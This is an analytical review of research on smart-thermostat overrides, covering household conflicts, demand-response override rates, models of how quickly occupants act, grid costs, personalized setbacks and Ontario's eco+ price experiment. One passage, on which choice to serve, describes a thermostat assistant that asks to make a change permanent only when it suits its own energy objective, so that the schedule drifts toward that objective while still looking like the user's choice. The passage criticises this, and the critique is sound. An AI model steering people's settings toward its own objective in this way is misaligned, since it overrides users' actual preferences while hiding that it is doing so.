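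The timing of overrides gives some further support to the idea that people override because they have new information. In California, heating overrides were most common in the morning and early evening, while cooling overrides increased through the day until about 6 p.m. Among people living alone, many overrides came in the middle of weekday mornings, when a typical schedule is set for an empty house. Some of these people were probably spending the day at home. To separate new information from temptation, researchers would have to ask people the next morning whether they regretted the change, or offer them a way to make overriding harder and see who took it, and the Californian experiments did neither.

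### Conflict at the thermostat

Brandon and colleagues did not know who in the household had changed the thermostat settings. Recruiters had excluded homes where another adult would object to the trial, which probably removed some of the worst disputes. Any number of phones could share one login, and if two people changed the settings at the same time, the app kept whichever change came last.

In *Thermostat wars?*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) asked people about the conversations behind such changes. They recruited 112 people in shared homes in Columbus, Ohio, in autumn 2017. Every evening for two weeks, they asked each person whether anybody had adjusted the thermostat and about any discussion of the temperature. They counted a discussion as an agreement if people agreed throughout, a compromise if they disagreed at first but agreed by the end, and a conflict if they still disagreed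 at the end. The responses included 55 agreements, 58 compromises and 31 conflicts, as well as many discussions too vague to classify.

Sintov and colleagues found fewer thermostat adjustments on days with a conflict, though they had expected more. After controlling for whether anyone felt uncomfortable, the odds of an adjustment on those days were roughly a quarter of the odds on days without a conflict. Agreements and compromises each more than doubled the odds. In these homes, an adjustment was more often a joint decision than part of a conflict, and an untouched thermostat could mean that someone had lost an argument.

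Women may have lost these conflicts more often than men. They reported discomfort on more days (an average of 0.77 against 0.21 over the two weeks) and were less likely to report agreements and compromises. Sintov and colleagues suggest that other people may give way more readily when a man asks for a change. Their data can't confirm this, because nobody recorded who had raised the subject and only one person in each household kept a diary, though two people may describe the same conversation differently. The participants were also mostly white, well-off graduates, and the data include only 31 conflicts.

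Household disagreement can't explain all overrides, because people who live alone also override. People in the single-occupant homes changed the thermostat by hand an average of 0.9 times a day, excluding homes with fewer than ten manual changes. After a change that left people about 2°F too cold, half of the overrides came within 28 minutes in single-occupant homes and within 30 minutes across all homes. The similar timing suggests that discomfort prompts people to act in much the same way whether or not they live alone, but it doesn't show whose discomfort led to the overrides in shared homes. In Sintov's diaries, having a programmed schedule made no detectable difference to whether anyone adjusted the thermostat on a given day.

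### Which choice to serve

One argument for following the schedule is that people set it when they are calm and can weigh the whole winter's bills. But someone who overrides it has the advantage of knowing how the room feels. In the California homes, the schedules were weak evidence of considered judgement, because a website had suggested many of the temperatures and warned people who wanted warmer ones.

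An optimizing assistant can follow the override tonight and return to the schedule tomorrow. That is the right response if a child is home from school, and a tolerable one if someone gave in to temptation, since the mistake wastes only an evening's heating. If the household overrides the same setpoint night after night, the assistant has much better grounds to ask whether the schedule is wrong than it would after a single override. Someone who wants protection from temptation can request it, for example by setting a limit in advance. A schedule alone isn't such a request, because people also write schedules to avoid adjusting the thermostat four times a day.

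Brandon and colleagues report that when a user of the Californian app chose a temporary setting that saved energy, the app asked whether to make it permanent. They mention no similar question for people who kept turning the heating up. An assistant that asks only when an override suits its own objective will move the schedule towards that objective over time, and the schedule will still look like the user's own choice.

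When two people disagree, following the latest override favours whoever adjusts the temperature last. Sintov and colleagues propose that each occupant enter a preferred temperature and current comfort, so that the system can negotiate between them. So far, only simulations and very small trials have tested the idea. It would at least record the preferences of people who had stopped arguing, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's comfort and whether the person who pays the bill should get more.

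A household's gas use is a poor measure of how well its thermostat serves it. For example, a home might have stayed at 67°F for sixteen hours a day, although it was empty for eight of them. A new thermostat holds it at 63°F during the empty hours and 71°F during the others. Heat loss depends roughly on the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, and the average indoor temperature hasn't changed, so the home burns about as much gas as before. An engineer would count the hours at 63°F as a saving and the hours at 71°F as a failure to comply, but the occupants have warmer evenings for about the same gas bill.

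The recruiters had promised savings, but also that "you'll always come home to a house at the perfect temperature". The engineers' system-defined optimum is the lowest energy use, and by that standard turning up the heating on arrival defeats the purpose of the device, but for a user who accepted the thermostat for its comfort, the device is working as advertised. In their conclusion, Brandon and colleagues ask why people like smart thermostats so much if the savings are so small, and similarly suggest that consumers may value them as a way to cope with extreme weather.

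The missing savings still matter to the public. Utilities subsidise these thermostats because they expect lower consumption, and if consumption doesn't fall, the money could do more good elsewhere. It is unclear whether the households benefited, because the experiments measured hourly electricity use and daily gas use but not comfort. The same results could come from homes that became more pleasant at the same cost or from people repeatedly spending money they had meant to save.

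## Overrides during utility demand-response events

The households in the California experiments overrode schedules that were at least nominally their own. During a demand-response event, people override a change that a utility pays them to accept, and estimates of how often they do so differ almost threefold. In *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021) examined 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019 and found an overall override rate of 12.9%. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports that users overrode 35% of direct load control events, in which the utility changes the setpoint itself. A utility would expect to lose about one home in eight during an event on the first estimate and more than one in three on the second.

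### Why the rates differ

The 35% comes from records that ecobee's customers donate for research. Sarran's team used the same donation programme, according to Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) in *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, so the brand of thermostat can't explain the gap. But researchers draw different samples from these records. Tomat's sample of 13,145 homes was 86% Canadian, while about 90% of the single-occupant homes that Michael Kane and Kunind Sharma studied in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* were in the United States. Only 1,398 of Tomat's homes had joined a demand-response programme. Removing cold months and homes without active cooling left 990 thermostats and 1,509 events, or about one and a half events per thermostat. With so few events per home, the override rate depends heavily on which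 utilities' programmes are in the sample.

Those programmes ran events of different lengths. The average event in Sarran's data started around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. In the Massachusetts pilot that Kane and Sharma cite, up to three times as many participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event as of a three-hour one. That gap is about as wide as the one between the two studies.

Researchers also count different things as overrides. Tomat and colleagues noticed that many people changed the setpoint before an event, which they could do because the utility had notified them a day ahead. When the event ended, the thermostat returned to that manual setting instead of the schedule. Tomat's team counts both these people and those who interrupt an event as overriders. Sarran's team, which looked at interruptions, would not have counted the people who changed the setpoint beforehand,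 because they overrode their own schedule and let the event run.

The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Suppose every home overrides 12.9% of its events, independently each time. After three events, 34% of homes will have overridden at least once, so a utility could truthfully report overrides in 13% of events or 34% of homes. In practice, the same people tend to override repeatedly, so the share of homes would be smaller. Leaving out empty homes would also raise the rate. If nobody was home for 63% of events, a 12.9% override rate across all events would become 35% across events with somebody home. That correction is hard to make because motion sensors often miss people who are there. Tomat and colleagues decided against using the occupancy readings, partly for that reason and partly because some households had withheld them.

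For ordinary summer events of a few hours, the lower figure has more support. Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response*, found that roughly 15% of participants left an event in Southern California Edison's 2019 programme. Bourg and colleagues cite a rate of 14.8% for the Californian part of Sarran's data. Both figures come from the same state and summer and may include some of the same homes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent samples. Rates above 30% are not unusual elsewhere, and Tomat and colleagues mention one of 39%. Separating differences in behaviour from differences in counting would require applying both sets of counting rules to the same events.

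### Who overrides

Sarran and colleagues looked for predictors with a decision tree, a method that repeatedly splits the data by whichever question best separates overridden events from the rest. The override rate depended particularly on how often the occupants changed their setpoint on ordinary days, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and the household's earlier experience of demand response. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), applied regression to data from about 5,000 enrolled American households and identified indoor and outdoor temperature, housing type, and the household's past events and overrides as factors. Semi-detached houses generally had the highest override rates, for no obvious reason.

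The two studies agree about heat, but Bourg's test of 63 homes doesn't fully match them. On hotter days, more thermostats completed their events because fewer rejected the signal at the start, while the share of partial opt-outs stayed about the same. The sample is small, and the effect of heat is hard to study with event data because events mostly happen on hot days. For its own events in the summer of 2019, for example, ecobee chose the days using temperature triggers, which left few mild afternoons for comparison.

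The evidence on event length conflicts too. Length mattered in Sarran and colleagues' study and in the Massachusetts pilot, but Craig and colleagues found that about the same share of people left an event however long it was. Perhaps most overrides happen early, so a third or fourth hour adds few more, whereas an eight-hour event also affects people coming home from work.

People may also override because they are tired of being contacted. In spring 2025, Bourg and colleagues tried changing the setback every hour to follow the price of electricity, so participants could receive up to seven notices in one control period. No thermostat completed all of its signals on any test day. The researchers attribute this to notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction.

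Because overriding is linked to everyday habits, some of Sarran's 12.9% would probably have adjusted the thermostat on any afternoon. People living alone changed the setpoint by hand about 0.9 times a day in Kane and Sharma's data. If those changes fell at random over sixteen waking hours, about 15% of three-hour periods would contain at least one, even on days with no event. The true share is lower, because people make changes in bursts and mostly in the morning and evening, many changes save energy, and the sample left out people who rarely touched the thermostat. To measure how many people object to an event, a utility should subtract from the override rate the rate of similar changes during the same hours on comparable days without an event.

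The NREL result on past overrides is useful for forecasting but doesn't show why people override repeatedly. Someone may do so because their bedroom is under the roof, because they are ill, or because they have learned that overriding is easy. Utilities also remove some frequent overriders, so households that have been through many events are partly selected for overriding less often.

### How long people wait

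Kane and Sharma tried to predict when people would act. Their full dataset covered 27,764 thermostats, but they concentrated on the single-occupant homes. For each manual change they recorded its size, d, and the time, t, since the setpoint had last changed for any reason. They kept only changes made within two hours, and only if motion sensors suggested that the person had been at home throughout. Half of the 2°F changes came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8°F changes within about 15. For air conditioning they fitted this curve to the median:

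t = 0.537 × e^(−0.083d) hours

Each extra degree of temperature change shortens the wait before an override by about 8%, so the estimated wait is 27 minutes for a 2°F change and 17 minutes for an 8°F change. Kane and Sharma call the temperature change the "degree of discomfort" because they reason that greater discomfort makes people act sooner. They suggest that utilities could use this relationship to decide how far to move the setpoint and for how long.

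Utilities would need to be careful, because d is the size of the change the person makes, not of the setback. A utility that raises the setpoint by 4°F doesn't know whether a given customer will respond by lowering it 2°F or 8°F. Also, many of the changes were corrections people made to their own earlier settings, and the dataset had too few demand-response events to analyze separately.

The medians also leave out everyone who did nothing. Kane and Sharma conclude that half of occupants will correct a 2°F discomfort in under half an hour, but the data support this only for occupants who made a correction. In a hundred homes with Sarran's override rate, about thirteen would override an event. If the timing carried over, six or seven homes would do so in the first half hour, rather than the fifty that Kane and Sharma's conclusion implies. The two-hour limit also makes the waits look shorter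 because it excludes the people who took longest.

About a quarter of the overrides came within ten minutes, when most houses would barely have begun to warm up or cool down. Kane and Sharma recognize that these people had probably seen the display, heard the equipment or expected the change. Some may have disliked the new setting more than the temperature.

Sharma (2025), in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, renames d the "degree of override", a more accurate label. When Sharma used the curve to predict individual cases, the typical error was about 55 minutes for heating and 58 for cooling. Assuming that everyone acts after 90 minutes gave errors of 62 and 64 minutes, so knowing the size of the override improves the prediction by only six or seven minutes.

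Sharma then proposes that discomfort accumulates, so a slightly warm room might eventually prompt the same response that a hot room prompts quickly. Using data from 634 thermostats with at least 25 manual changes each, Sharma compares this theory with two simpler ones, that people act when the temperature leaves their comfort zone or after a fixed delay. The accumulation model was better at ranking moments by how likely an override was, but all three models did about equally well on a second measure, which scores yes-or-no predictions. The evidence for the theory is still modest, but if discomfort does accumulate, utilities need to consider how long a setback lasts when judging whether it is tolerable.

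### The thermostat as a valve

A person who lowers the thermostat by 8°F may be much hotter than someone who lowers it by 2°F, or may just want the room to cool faster. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and identified two beliefs about how thermostats work. People who hold the feedback theory think the thermostat keeps the furnace on until the house reaches the chosen temperature, so a higher setting makes the furnace run longer but no harder. People who hold the valve theory think the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. Engineers consider the feedback theory correct for an ordinary furnace that runs at one speed.

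Kempton estimated that 25 to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory, but the evidence was thin. In detailed interviews with twelve people, two described the full theory and at least three described part of it. In a Welsh survey of 38 homes, 62% of residents thought turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house sooner. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24 and 46% would turn the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on which comparisons earlier questions had prompted.

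Even if only a quarter of people believe the valve theory, the size of an override is a poor measure of discomfort. Someone who believes it and is in a hurry would make a large change soon after noticing the heat, and enough such people would produce the same pattern that Kane and Sharma attribute to discomfort. Kane and Sharma also discuss the valve theory, and they see a sign of it in the roughly 20% of users who made several more changes in a row after an initial one. But if some users turn the dial further than they need to, d can't simply measure how uncomfortable they were.

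A thermostat log can't reliably identify valve theorists either. Kempton matched the records of two New Jersey homes to the two theories without interviewing the residents, and warned that family disagreements could also cause frequent changes. Bill, one of the Michigan interviewees, was convinced that a higher setting heated the house faster, but he sometimes set the dial only to the temperature he wanted because blasting the heat felt "sinful". In a log, he would look like someone who held the feedback theory.

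Kempton also argued that the valve theory often works well in practice. When a cold house is heated, the walls and furniture stay cold after the air has reached the right temperature, so people still feel chilly. Setting the heat too high and then turning it down makes them comfortable sooner. The valve theory also correctly implies that a lower setting uses less fuel. One interviewee's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, had concluded that turning the heating down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat everything in the morning.

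Someone who sets the thermostat to 70°F on a hot afternoon may sensibly want quick relief without wanting the house kept at 70°F. If they raise the setting once the house has cooled, the new setting is better evidence of the temperature they like. If they don't, they may be comfortable at 70°F, or they may have forgotten about it.

### Reasons people give

Asking people soon after they act can help separate discomfort from other motives. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* reports on short phone surveys sent to adults in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado in autumn 2023. Some surveys followed a thermostat change and others arrived at random times. People completed 528 surveys and gave a reason for their actions in 220. In 118 of those 220 (54%), they were reacting to being too hot or too cold. Answers also mentioned the weather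 outside 36 times, other people 19 times, routine 18 times and money only once.

These results partly support Kane and Sharma's assumption, since discomfort was by far the most common reason. But the question covered everything people had done in the past hour that might affect their comfort, including opening windows, changing clothes and switching on fans, so the 54% isn't a share of thermostat overrides. The surveys also took place on ordinary days, when nobody would lose a payment by changing the thermostat. The participants were volunteers, and most of the data came from mild weather. The researchers have planned a second phase in which they control the thermostats in these homes to imitate demand-response events.

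People reported using portable heaters only in the surveys sent at random, never in those sent after a thermostat change. There were too few cases to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that someone who plugs in a heater may not adjust the thermostat. A person who is cold during a winter event could do the same. The utility would then record no override, but the saving would be smaller than it expected because electric heaters use a lot of power.

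### What overrides cost the grid

Sarran and colleagues found that overrides reduced the expected savings by roughly the same proportion as the override rate. Craig and colleagues, who modelled 403 thermostats in Southern California Edison's programme, found a much greater loss. About 15% of participants left an event, but overrides halved the savings in cooling power.

Both could be right, depending on how much extra power overriding homes draw. Let p be the share of homes that override, s the power saved by a home that doesn't, and r the extra power, above its normal use, that an overriding home draws while it cools back down. The average saving falls from s to (1 − p)s − pr, so overrides remove a share p(1 + r/s) of it. If overriding homes just return to normal use, r is zero and 15% of homes overriding removes 15% of the savings. For the same 15% to remove half the savings, r has to be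 about 2.3 times s.

That would take a lot of extra power in the best hour of an event, when SMUD's homes in Sacramento saved 1.32 kilowatts each. In the worst hour they saved only 0.34 kilowatts, and overriding homes would need to draw just 0.8 kilowatts more than usual. Craig's hourly results are similar. Overrides did the least harm in the first hour, and by the last hour they had raised the cooling load above what it would have been without an event. The two studies' results may therefore differ mainly because they account differently for air conditioners catching up, though differences in the homes or the models could also be responsible.

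Grid planners care most about savings during shortages. They use a measure called effective load-carrying capability, which is roughly the extra demand a resource lets the grid serve without becoming less reliable, as a share of the resource's nominal size. Craig and colleagues estimated that overrides lowered it from 34% to 25%. *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav, 2023), a later paper on alternative programme designs in California, found that overrides would hardly matter if events lasted one hour, but could remove 60% of the reliability value of events lasting three or four hours. Both papers combine observed overrides with models of homes and the power system, so the percentages depend on those models.

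Utilities that promise to cut demand by a set amount may have to pay penalties when they fall short. Kane and Sharma put these penalties at $3.7 million in 2017, citing a report by PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States.

A utility could avoid these losses by preventing overrides altogether, as happened during an event in Colorado, but fewer people would join. Tomat and colleagues cite research showing that people are much more willing to enrol if they can stop an event. Even if overrides halve the savings per home, a programme that allows them saves more in total than one that doesn't, provided it attracts more than twice as many homes. A utility could also run shorter events, which lose less to overrides, but to cover a four-hour shortage it would have to divide its customers into groups and run an event for each group in turn.

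### Larger setbacks for people who don't object

Utilities could also stop giving every home the same setback. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response*, from Northeastern University, notes that utilities may raise cooling setpoints by 2 to 6°F for hours, regardless of occupants' comfort. It uses more than 151,000 recorded interactions with ecobee thermostats to predict how tailoring setbacks to each home would affect overrides and savings. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, the source of the 35% figure, uses people's general behaviour and preferences to classify them as "compliant" or "non-compliant" before they experience any event. Utilities could then focus on the people most likely to comply.

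Both proposals rely on predictions from past records. A reasonably accurate version of either would almost certainly reduce overrides, because it would give smaller setbacks to the people most likely to reject larger ones, but it could do so without making people any more comfortable on average.

There is a good case for tailoring setbacks to each household. A 4°F setback may be trivial for someone with a cool basement and miserable for someone with a newborn upstairs. If the second household would accept 2°F but overrides 4°F, the smaller setback is better for both the household and the grid. *How can we make demand response programs more attractive to residential customers*, from the building simulation association IBPSA-USA, argues that people who feel comfortable and respected are more likely to stay enrolled, and that a programme's long-term value depends more on retention than on the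 savings from a single event.

A utility that lowers the setback in some homes has to raise it in others to reach the total reduction it needs. Suppose a hundred homes each accept a 3°F setback, and the utility lowers it to 1°F in the forty it identifies as likely to override. To keep the total at 300 degrees, and so very roughly the same savings, it has to raise the setback in the other sixty to 4.3°F. If every home receives SMUD's $25 for the summer, the forty homes earn $25 per degree and the other sixty earn less than $6.

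The utility has only inferred that the sixty mind the heat less, mostly from how seldom they touch their thermostats, and it isn't paying them more for the larger setback. Unequal setbacks might be fair if the sixty really did mind less and had agreed to the larger one, just as it is fair for some people to volunteer for night shifts at higher pay.

Many people leave a thermostat alone for other reasons. Some of the Delaware students didn't know how to use theirs, and most of the California homes that Méndez and colleagues studied stayed on the built-in schedules. In *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, a year-long study of 47 flats, residents in about a quarter of the flats rarely or never adjusted their radiator controls. An algorithm that took few adjustments as a sign of tolerance would mark all of these people as suitable for large setbacks, including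 some who may be at particular risk in extreme temperatures.

Kane and Sharma note that people who want to save energy may already keep their homes at the edge of what they find comfortable, so an event makes them extremely uncomfortable. Adding 4°F brings a household that cools to 80°F to save money up to 84°F, even though its setting makes it look more tolerant of heat than a household that cools to 74°F. Poorer households have more reason to save this way. Olawale (2022), in *Integrating complex human dimensions into residential demand flexibility program design*, estimates that under a uniform price-based scheme, the burden of peak-time energy could be up to eight times as heavy for low-income groups as for high-income ones.

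The evidence that poorer households respond differently to events is weaker. Among homes with one of the two thermostat brands, Bourg and colleagues found no significant difference in responses between those in designated low-income areas and those elsewhere. This is some reassurance that poorer participants aren't putting up with more discomfort, although the sample was small and equal override rates don't prove equal comfort.

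Personalizing setbacks lets a utility correct some of its mistakes. If a household's setback is too large, someone overrides it and the next one is smaller. But this only works in homes where the person who is too hot can and will use the thermostat. If that person doesn't know how, or has given up arguing about the temperature, the algorithm counts the event as a success and may increase the setback. Customers who realize that overriding leads to smaller setbacks also have a reason to override events they could have tolerated.

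A utility can avoid much of this by asking households. It could let them set the largest change they will accept, as ecobee's slider already does, and pay them more for each extra degree. It could limit the indoor temperature as well as the setback, which would protect the household at 80°F. It could also survey a random selection of homes after events, including those that never override. Most simply, it could use its predictions only to reduce setbacks. In the example, the forty sensitive homes would still get 1°F, but the other sixty would stay at 3°F. The total would fall from 300 degrees to 220, and the utility would have to make up the difference by enrolling more homes or paying volunteers to accept larger setbacks.

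## Automatic response to electricity prices in Ontario

ecobee introduced the slider on its thermostats in August 2019 as part of a software update called eco+, and a team of economists used the launch in Ontario to run an experiment. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied the part of eco+ that reacts to electricity prices by cooling the house while power is cheap and letting it warm up while power is dear. Brandon and colleagues had found no savings from smart thermostats in California, but this feature cut afternoon cooling sharply. Blonz's team also used the results to estimate how much money people need to save before they will put up with a warmer room.

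### Who ended up with the feature

Most Ontario households have paid time-of-use prices by default since 2012. On summer weekdays in 2019, electricity cost 13.4 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., about twice the overnight price. *The You in Time of Use* (Herter and Houle, 2019) cites an estimate that Ontario's switch to time-of-use prices, by itself, lowered peak use by only 0.7 to 2.1%.

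The new feature made the adjustment automatically. If a household had programmed 72°F for the afternoon, eco+ could raise the setpoint by one to four degrees, depending on the slider. A setting of 5 allowed the largest changes, and 1 switched the price feature off. During sign-up, users saw the slider already set to 4.

The researchers randomly chose 2,445 of 3,945 eligible thermostats, and on 6 August ecobee sent the owners of those thermostats emails and phone notifications about eco+. It sent nothing to the owners of the other 1,500. The main analysis covers the 2,133 thermostats with usable motion-sensor data, 1,319 of them in the group that was sent messages. As in the California experiments, the researchers scaled up the difference between the two groups to estimate the effect on those who used the feature.

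About 80% of the 1,319 encouraged households enrolled in eco+, but only 367 activated the price feature. To activate it, they had to name their electricity provider and confirm that they paid time-of-use prices. Only 62% of enrolled households named their provider, and 61% of those confirmed that they paid such prices. Since more than 90% of Ontario households do, many of those who dropped out were probably eligible. Blonz and colleagues think these households didn't have the information to hand. In an earlier pilot of the feature, Herter and Houle found that customers contacted support most often for help identifying their rate. ecobee still tells users to look for their rate on their bill or ask their utility.

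So households without the feature had rarely rejected a warmer afternoon. The results describe people who were able to finish the form and may pay more attention to their bills than most. They had also agreed to share thermostat data for research, though they did not know about this experiment.

### Where people set the slider

The slider data run until late January 2020 and cover 1,151 thermostats. At the start, 58% were at the default of 4, 22% were at 5, and the rest were lower. By January, 72% had the same setting as at the start. Among the 318 that had changed, 55% had moved towards comfort and 45% towards savings. Only 76 households had turned the slider down to 1, and another 100 had started at 1 and stayed there.

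Blonz and colleagues take this stability as a sign that discomfort didn't drive people to weaken the feature. But the 1,151 thermostats must include many on which the price feature never ran, since only 367 of the encouraged households activated it. The slider also affected other parts of eco+, such as how soon the thermostat treated a house as empty, but people without the price feature had much less reason to adjust it. From October the weather was too cool for air conditioning, so the later months provide little evidence about warm afternoons.

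The initial choices are more informative, because 42% of households picked something other than the default. In the pilot, 80% of customers chose the "Super Saver" setting. Herter and Houle explain that many saw the feature as a way to save money and trusted ecobee to balance savings and comfort. These customers stated a preference for saving but let the company decide how much comfort to give up. An executive said on the ecobee website, "We don't think people should ever be uncomfortable in their homes," and the company has promoted the slider in a way that makes the top setting sound as if it requires no loss of comfort.

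### Discomfort as a distance from July

To measure discomfort, the researchers compared the temperature in each home with the one its occupants had chosen before the feature arrived. For each hour, they calculated

discomfort = (average of |T − T*| over twelve five-minute readings) × M

where T is the indoor temperature, T* is the household's preferred temperature, and M is 1 if a sensor detected motion at any time in that hour and 0 if not. If someone who prefers 72°F spends an hour at 74°F, discomfort for that hour is two degrees. If nobody is home, it is zero. Because six degrees for ten minutes may feel worse than one degree for an hour, the researchers also calculated a version that uses the largest gap in the hour instead of the average.

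The preferred temperature, T*, is the average setpoint for the same hour and weekday in July 2019. The current setpoint could not be used because eco+ was changing it. If a thermostat was set to 73, 74, 74 and 73°F at three o'clock on four Tuesdays in July, T* for that hour on every Tuesday in August and September is 73.5°F.

The "preferred" temperature is the household's thermostat setting in July. Households were already paying more for afternoon power then, so if a family liked 73°F but programmed 76°F to save money, its preferred temperature is recorded as 76°F. If eco+ then lets the house reach 78°F, the formula counts two degrees of discomfort, although the house is five degrees warmer than the family likes. The formula could also overstate discomfort for a household that had never thought about its schedule and might even find a warmer room more comfortable.

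The motion sensor may also miss someone reading quietly in a hot room and count them as absent. With the absolute value, a house two degrees too cool counts the same as one two degrees too warm. This makes sense during pre-cooling, but on a mild day a house can sit well below its cooling setpoint without anyone minding. Comparing the two groups removes much of this error, since both had the same weather.

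People do seem to act on the discomfort the formula measures. In records from 2018, before eco+ existed, measured discomfort rose quickly just before people overrode their thermostats. Part of that rise comes from the formula itself, because measured discomfort jumps from zero when someone enters a warm house and sets off the sensor. But the indoor temperature had also been climbing for hours, and Blonz and colleagues note that arrivals were too few to explain all the overrides.

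### Less cooling and slightly warmer rooms

Among households that used the feature, the afternoon setpoint rose by 1.68°F on average and air conditioners ran about 44 minutes less during the six peak hours. The margin of error puts that reduction between roughly 30 and 58 minutes, so the feature clearly worked. Pre-cooling added little running time, and over the whole day air conditioners ran 47 minutes less. At the peak price, this saved a household C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day, or C$20 to C$27 over the summer, depending on the efficiency of its air conditioner.

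Blonz and colleagues describe the 44-minute reduction as an 88% cut, but the percentage is less reliable than the minutes. They divide the reduction among users by the control group's average running time, and users may have cooled their homes more than the control group did to begin with. The same calculation gives an impossible 128% cut for the third of households least often at home.

Demand Side Analytics' *Eco+ Thermostat Optimization Pilot* (2020), which ecobee paid for, estimated a 36% cut among customers of the Ontario utility Hydro One in the same summer. It is weaker in one respect because it compared users with similar non-users instead of relying on random assignment. Its figures imply that these customers would otherwise have used about 0.5 kilowatts for cooling in peak hours. If Blonz's households would have used the same amount, their reduction was between 50 and 67%. One of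 Blonz's co-authors, writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, put the reduction at roughly 60%, based on an earlier version of the analysis.

Estimates can change between versions for good reasons, but nobody can check these against a plan made in advance, because Blonz registered the trial in July 2021, a year and a half after data collection ended (Blonz, 2021, *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Pricing*).

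Measured discomfort in peak hours rose by 0.20°F on average, or 0.25°F when measured by the largest gap in each hour. These averages include many hours in which the sensors detected nobody. To see who was affected, the researchers divided the households into three equal groups by how often the sensors had detected motion on July afternoons.

| Effect of the feature | Often home | Sometimes home | Hardly home |
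|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in peak setpoint (°F) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Less cooling in peak hours (minutes a day) | 40 | 38 | 53 |
| Less cooling over the whole day (minutes) | 54 | 14 | 72 |
| Extra discomfort in peak hours (°F) | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The estimates come from Blonz, Palmer and colleagues' online appendix (2024), except for the minutes, which are the appendix's hourly effects multiplied by the number of hours in each price period. All the extra discomfort was in homes where people were usually in during the day. The other two thirds of households saved energy with no significant loss of comfort, which Blonz and colleagues call a win-win.

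That is very plausible for people who are out all afternoon, because nobody benefits from cooling an empty house. The evidence for the middle group is weaker. The study could have missed a rise in discomfort of up to a quarter of a degree. The group's energy saving over the whole day is also uncertain, because the estimates suggest extra cooling in the cheap hours. These households probably still saved money, since they used less power when it cost twice as much.

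### Four or five cents for a degree-hour

Only the households that were often home gave up measurable comfort for their savings. Blonz and colleagues estimate that these households saved roughly C$0.37 to C$0.57 per degree of discomfort. They divide the daily saving by the average rise in discomfort between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., which was 0.51 to 0.59°F. But that average rise lasted twelve hours, so half a degree amounts to six degree-hours of discomfort. The households therefore saved about 3 to 5 cents per degree-hour, a twelfth of the published figure.

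Their calculation also mixes two groups. The saving is an average over everyone who used the feature, while the discomfort belongs only to those who were often home. The researchers justify this by noting that air conditioners ran less by almost identical amounts in all three groups, which is roughly true of peak hours but not of the whole day. The estimates for the often-home group alone give a fairer comparison:

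- 54 fewer minutes of cooling a day, which saves C$0.25 to C$0.33 at the peak price
- 6.2 degree-hours of extra discomfort a day

Dividing savings by discomfort gives 4 to 5 cents per degree-hour, so mixing the groups made little difference here. Statistical uncertainty matters more, because the published margins of error for both allow a result as low as 1 cent or as high as 18.

The result describes the exchange the feature made for these households. Blonz calls it a "revealed preference trade-off" in the registration, but that reading requires a further assumption about how much trouble it is to refuse.

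Suppose a household values comfort at v dollars per degree-hour. Leaving the feature alone saves s dollars that day and costs D degree-hours of comfort. Overriding takes some effort, including noticing the heat and finding the phone, and the household would pay k dollars to avoid that effort. It leaves the feature alone as long as vD is no greater than s + k, so all that an observer can conclude is

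v ≤ (s + k) / D

If overriding takes no effort, a household that doesn't override, saving 29 cents and losing 6.2 degree-hours, must value comfort at no more than about 5 cents per degree-hour. That limit rises to 9 cents if avoiding the effort is worth 29 cents to the household, and to 21 cents if it is worth a dollar. The saving is so small that even a little effort changes the limit, and the experiment did not measure effort. Even if it had, the formula would give only an upper limit, and a household that doesn't mind the heat at all would behave the same way.

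The formula also assumes that people know how much they are saving. Herter and Houle report that customers in the pilot needed to see their savings before they believed the feature was working. Someone who overestimates the saving may put up with more heat than the actual saving is worth to them.

The slider gives a tighter limit, but only if people remember that it exists and realise that it is the reason the house is warm. Turning it down takes effort once and restores comfort for the rest of the summer. Over the 93 weekdays on which the feature might run, an often-home household would save C$23 to C$31 and bear about 570 degree-hours of discomfort, so a dollar's worth of effort would hardly affect the limit.

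Electricity prices have changed since the experiment, which shows another weakness of reading the figure as a preference. The figure can change with the price of electricity even if people feel the same about a warm room. Toronto Hydro (2025) listed a peak price of 20.3 cents from November 2025, about 50% higher than in 2019. If the same households had the same warm afternoons at that price and still did nothing, the calculation would put their price for a degree-hour at 6 to 8 cents. That figure would then have fallen when Ontario lowered its prices in November 2026 (Arsenych, 2026, *Ontario's electricity rates are falling this November*). Ontario also gives customers a rebate, which complicates the exact figures.

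### The case against default bias

Blonz and colleagues conclude that their results "do not just reflect a default bias", in which people stay with whatever the thermostat does. They reason that customers do override occasionally, so the effort can't be prohibitive. About 77% of the households overrode their thermostats during peak hours at least once, so they evidently knew how to use the device, unlike many of the Delaware students. In hours when an override was in effect, the average setpoint returned to about where it would have been without the feature.

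This is good evidence that most households could refuse, but much weaker evidence that the effort of refusing was small enough to leave out of the calculation. A person who overrides on the hottest day of August shows that avoiding the discomfort mattered more to them than the saving and the effort combined. On an ordinary day, with 30 cents at stake, the same effort might be enough to stop them.

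Blonz and colleagues argue that infrequent overrides suggest that avoiding discomfort takes little effort. This doesn't follow, because overrides would also be infrequent if it took a lot of effort. Telling these cases apart requires independent evidence of either effort or discomfort.

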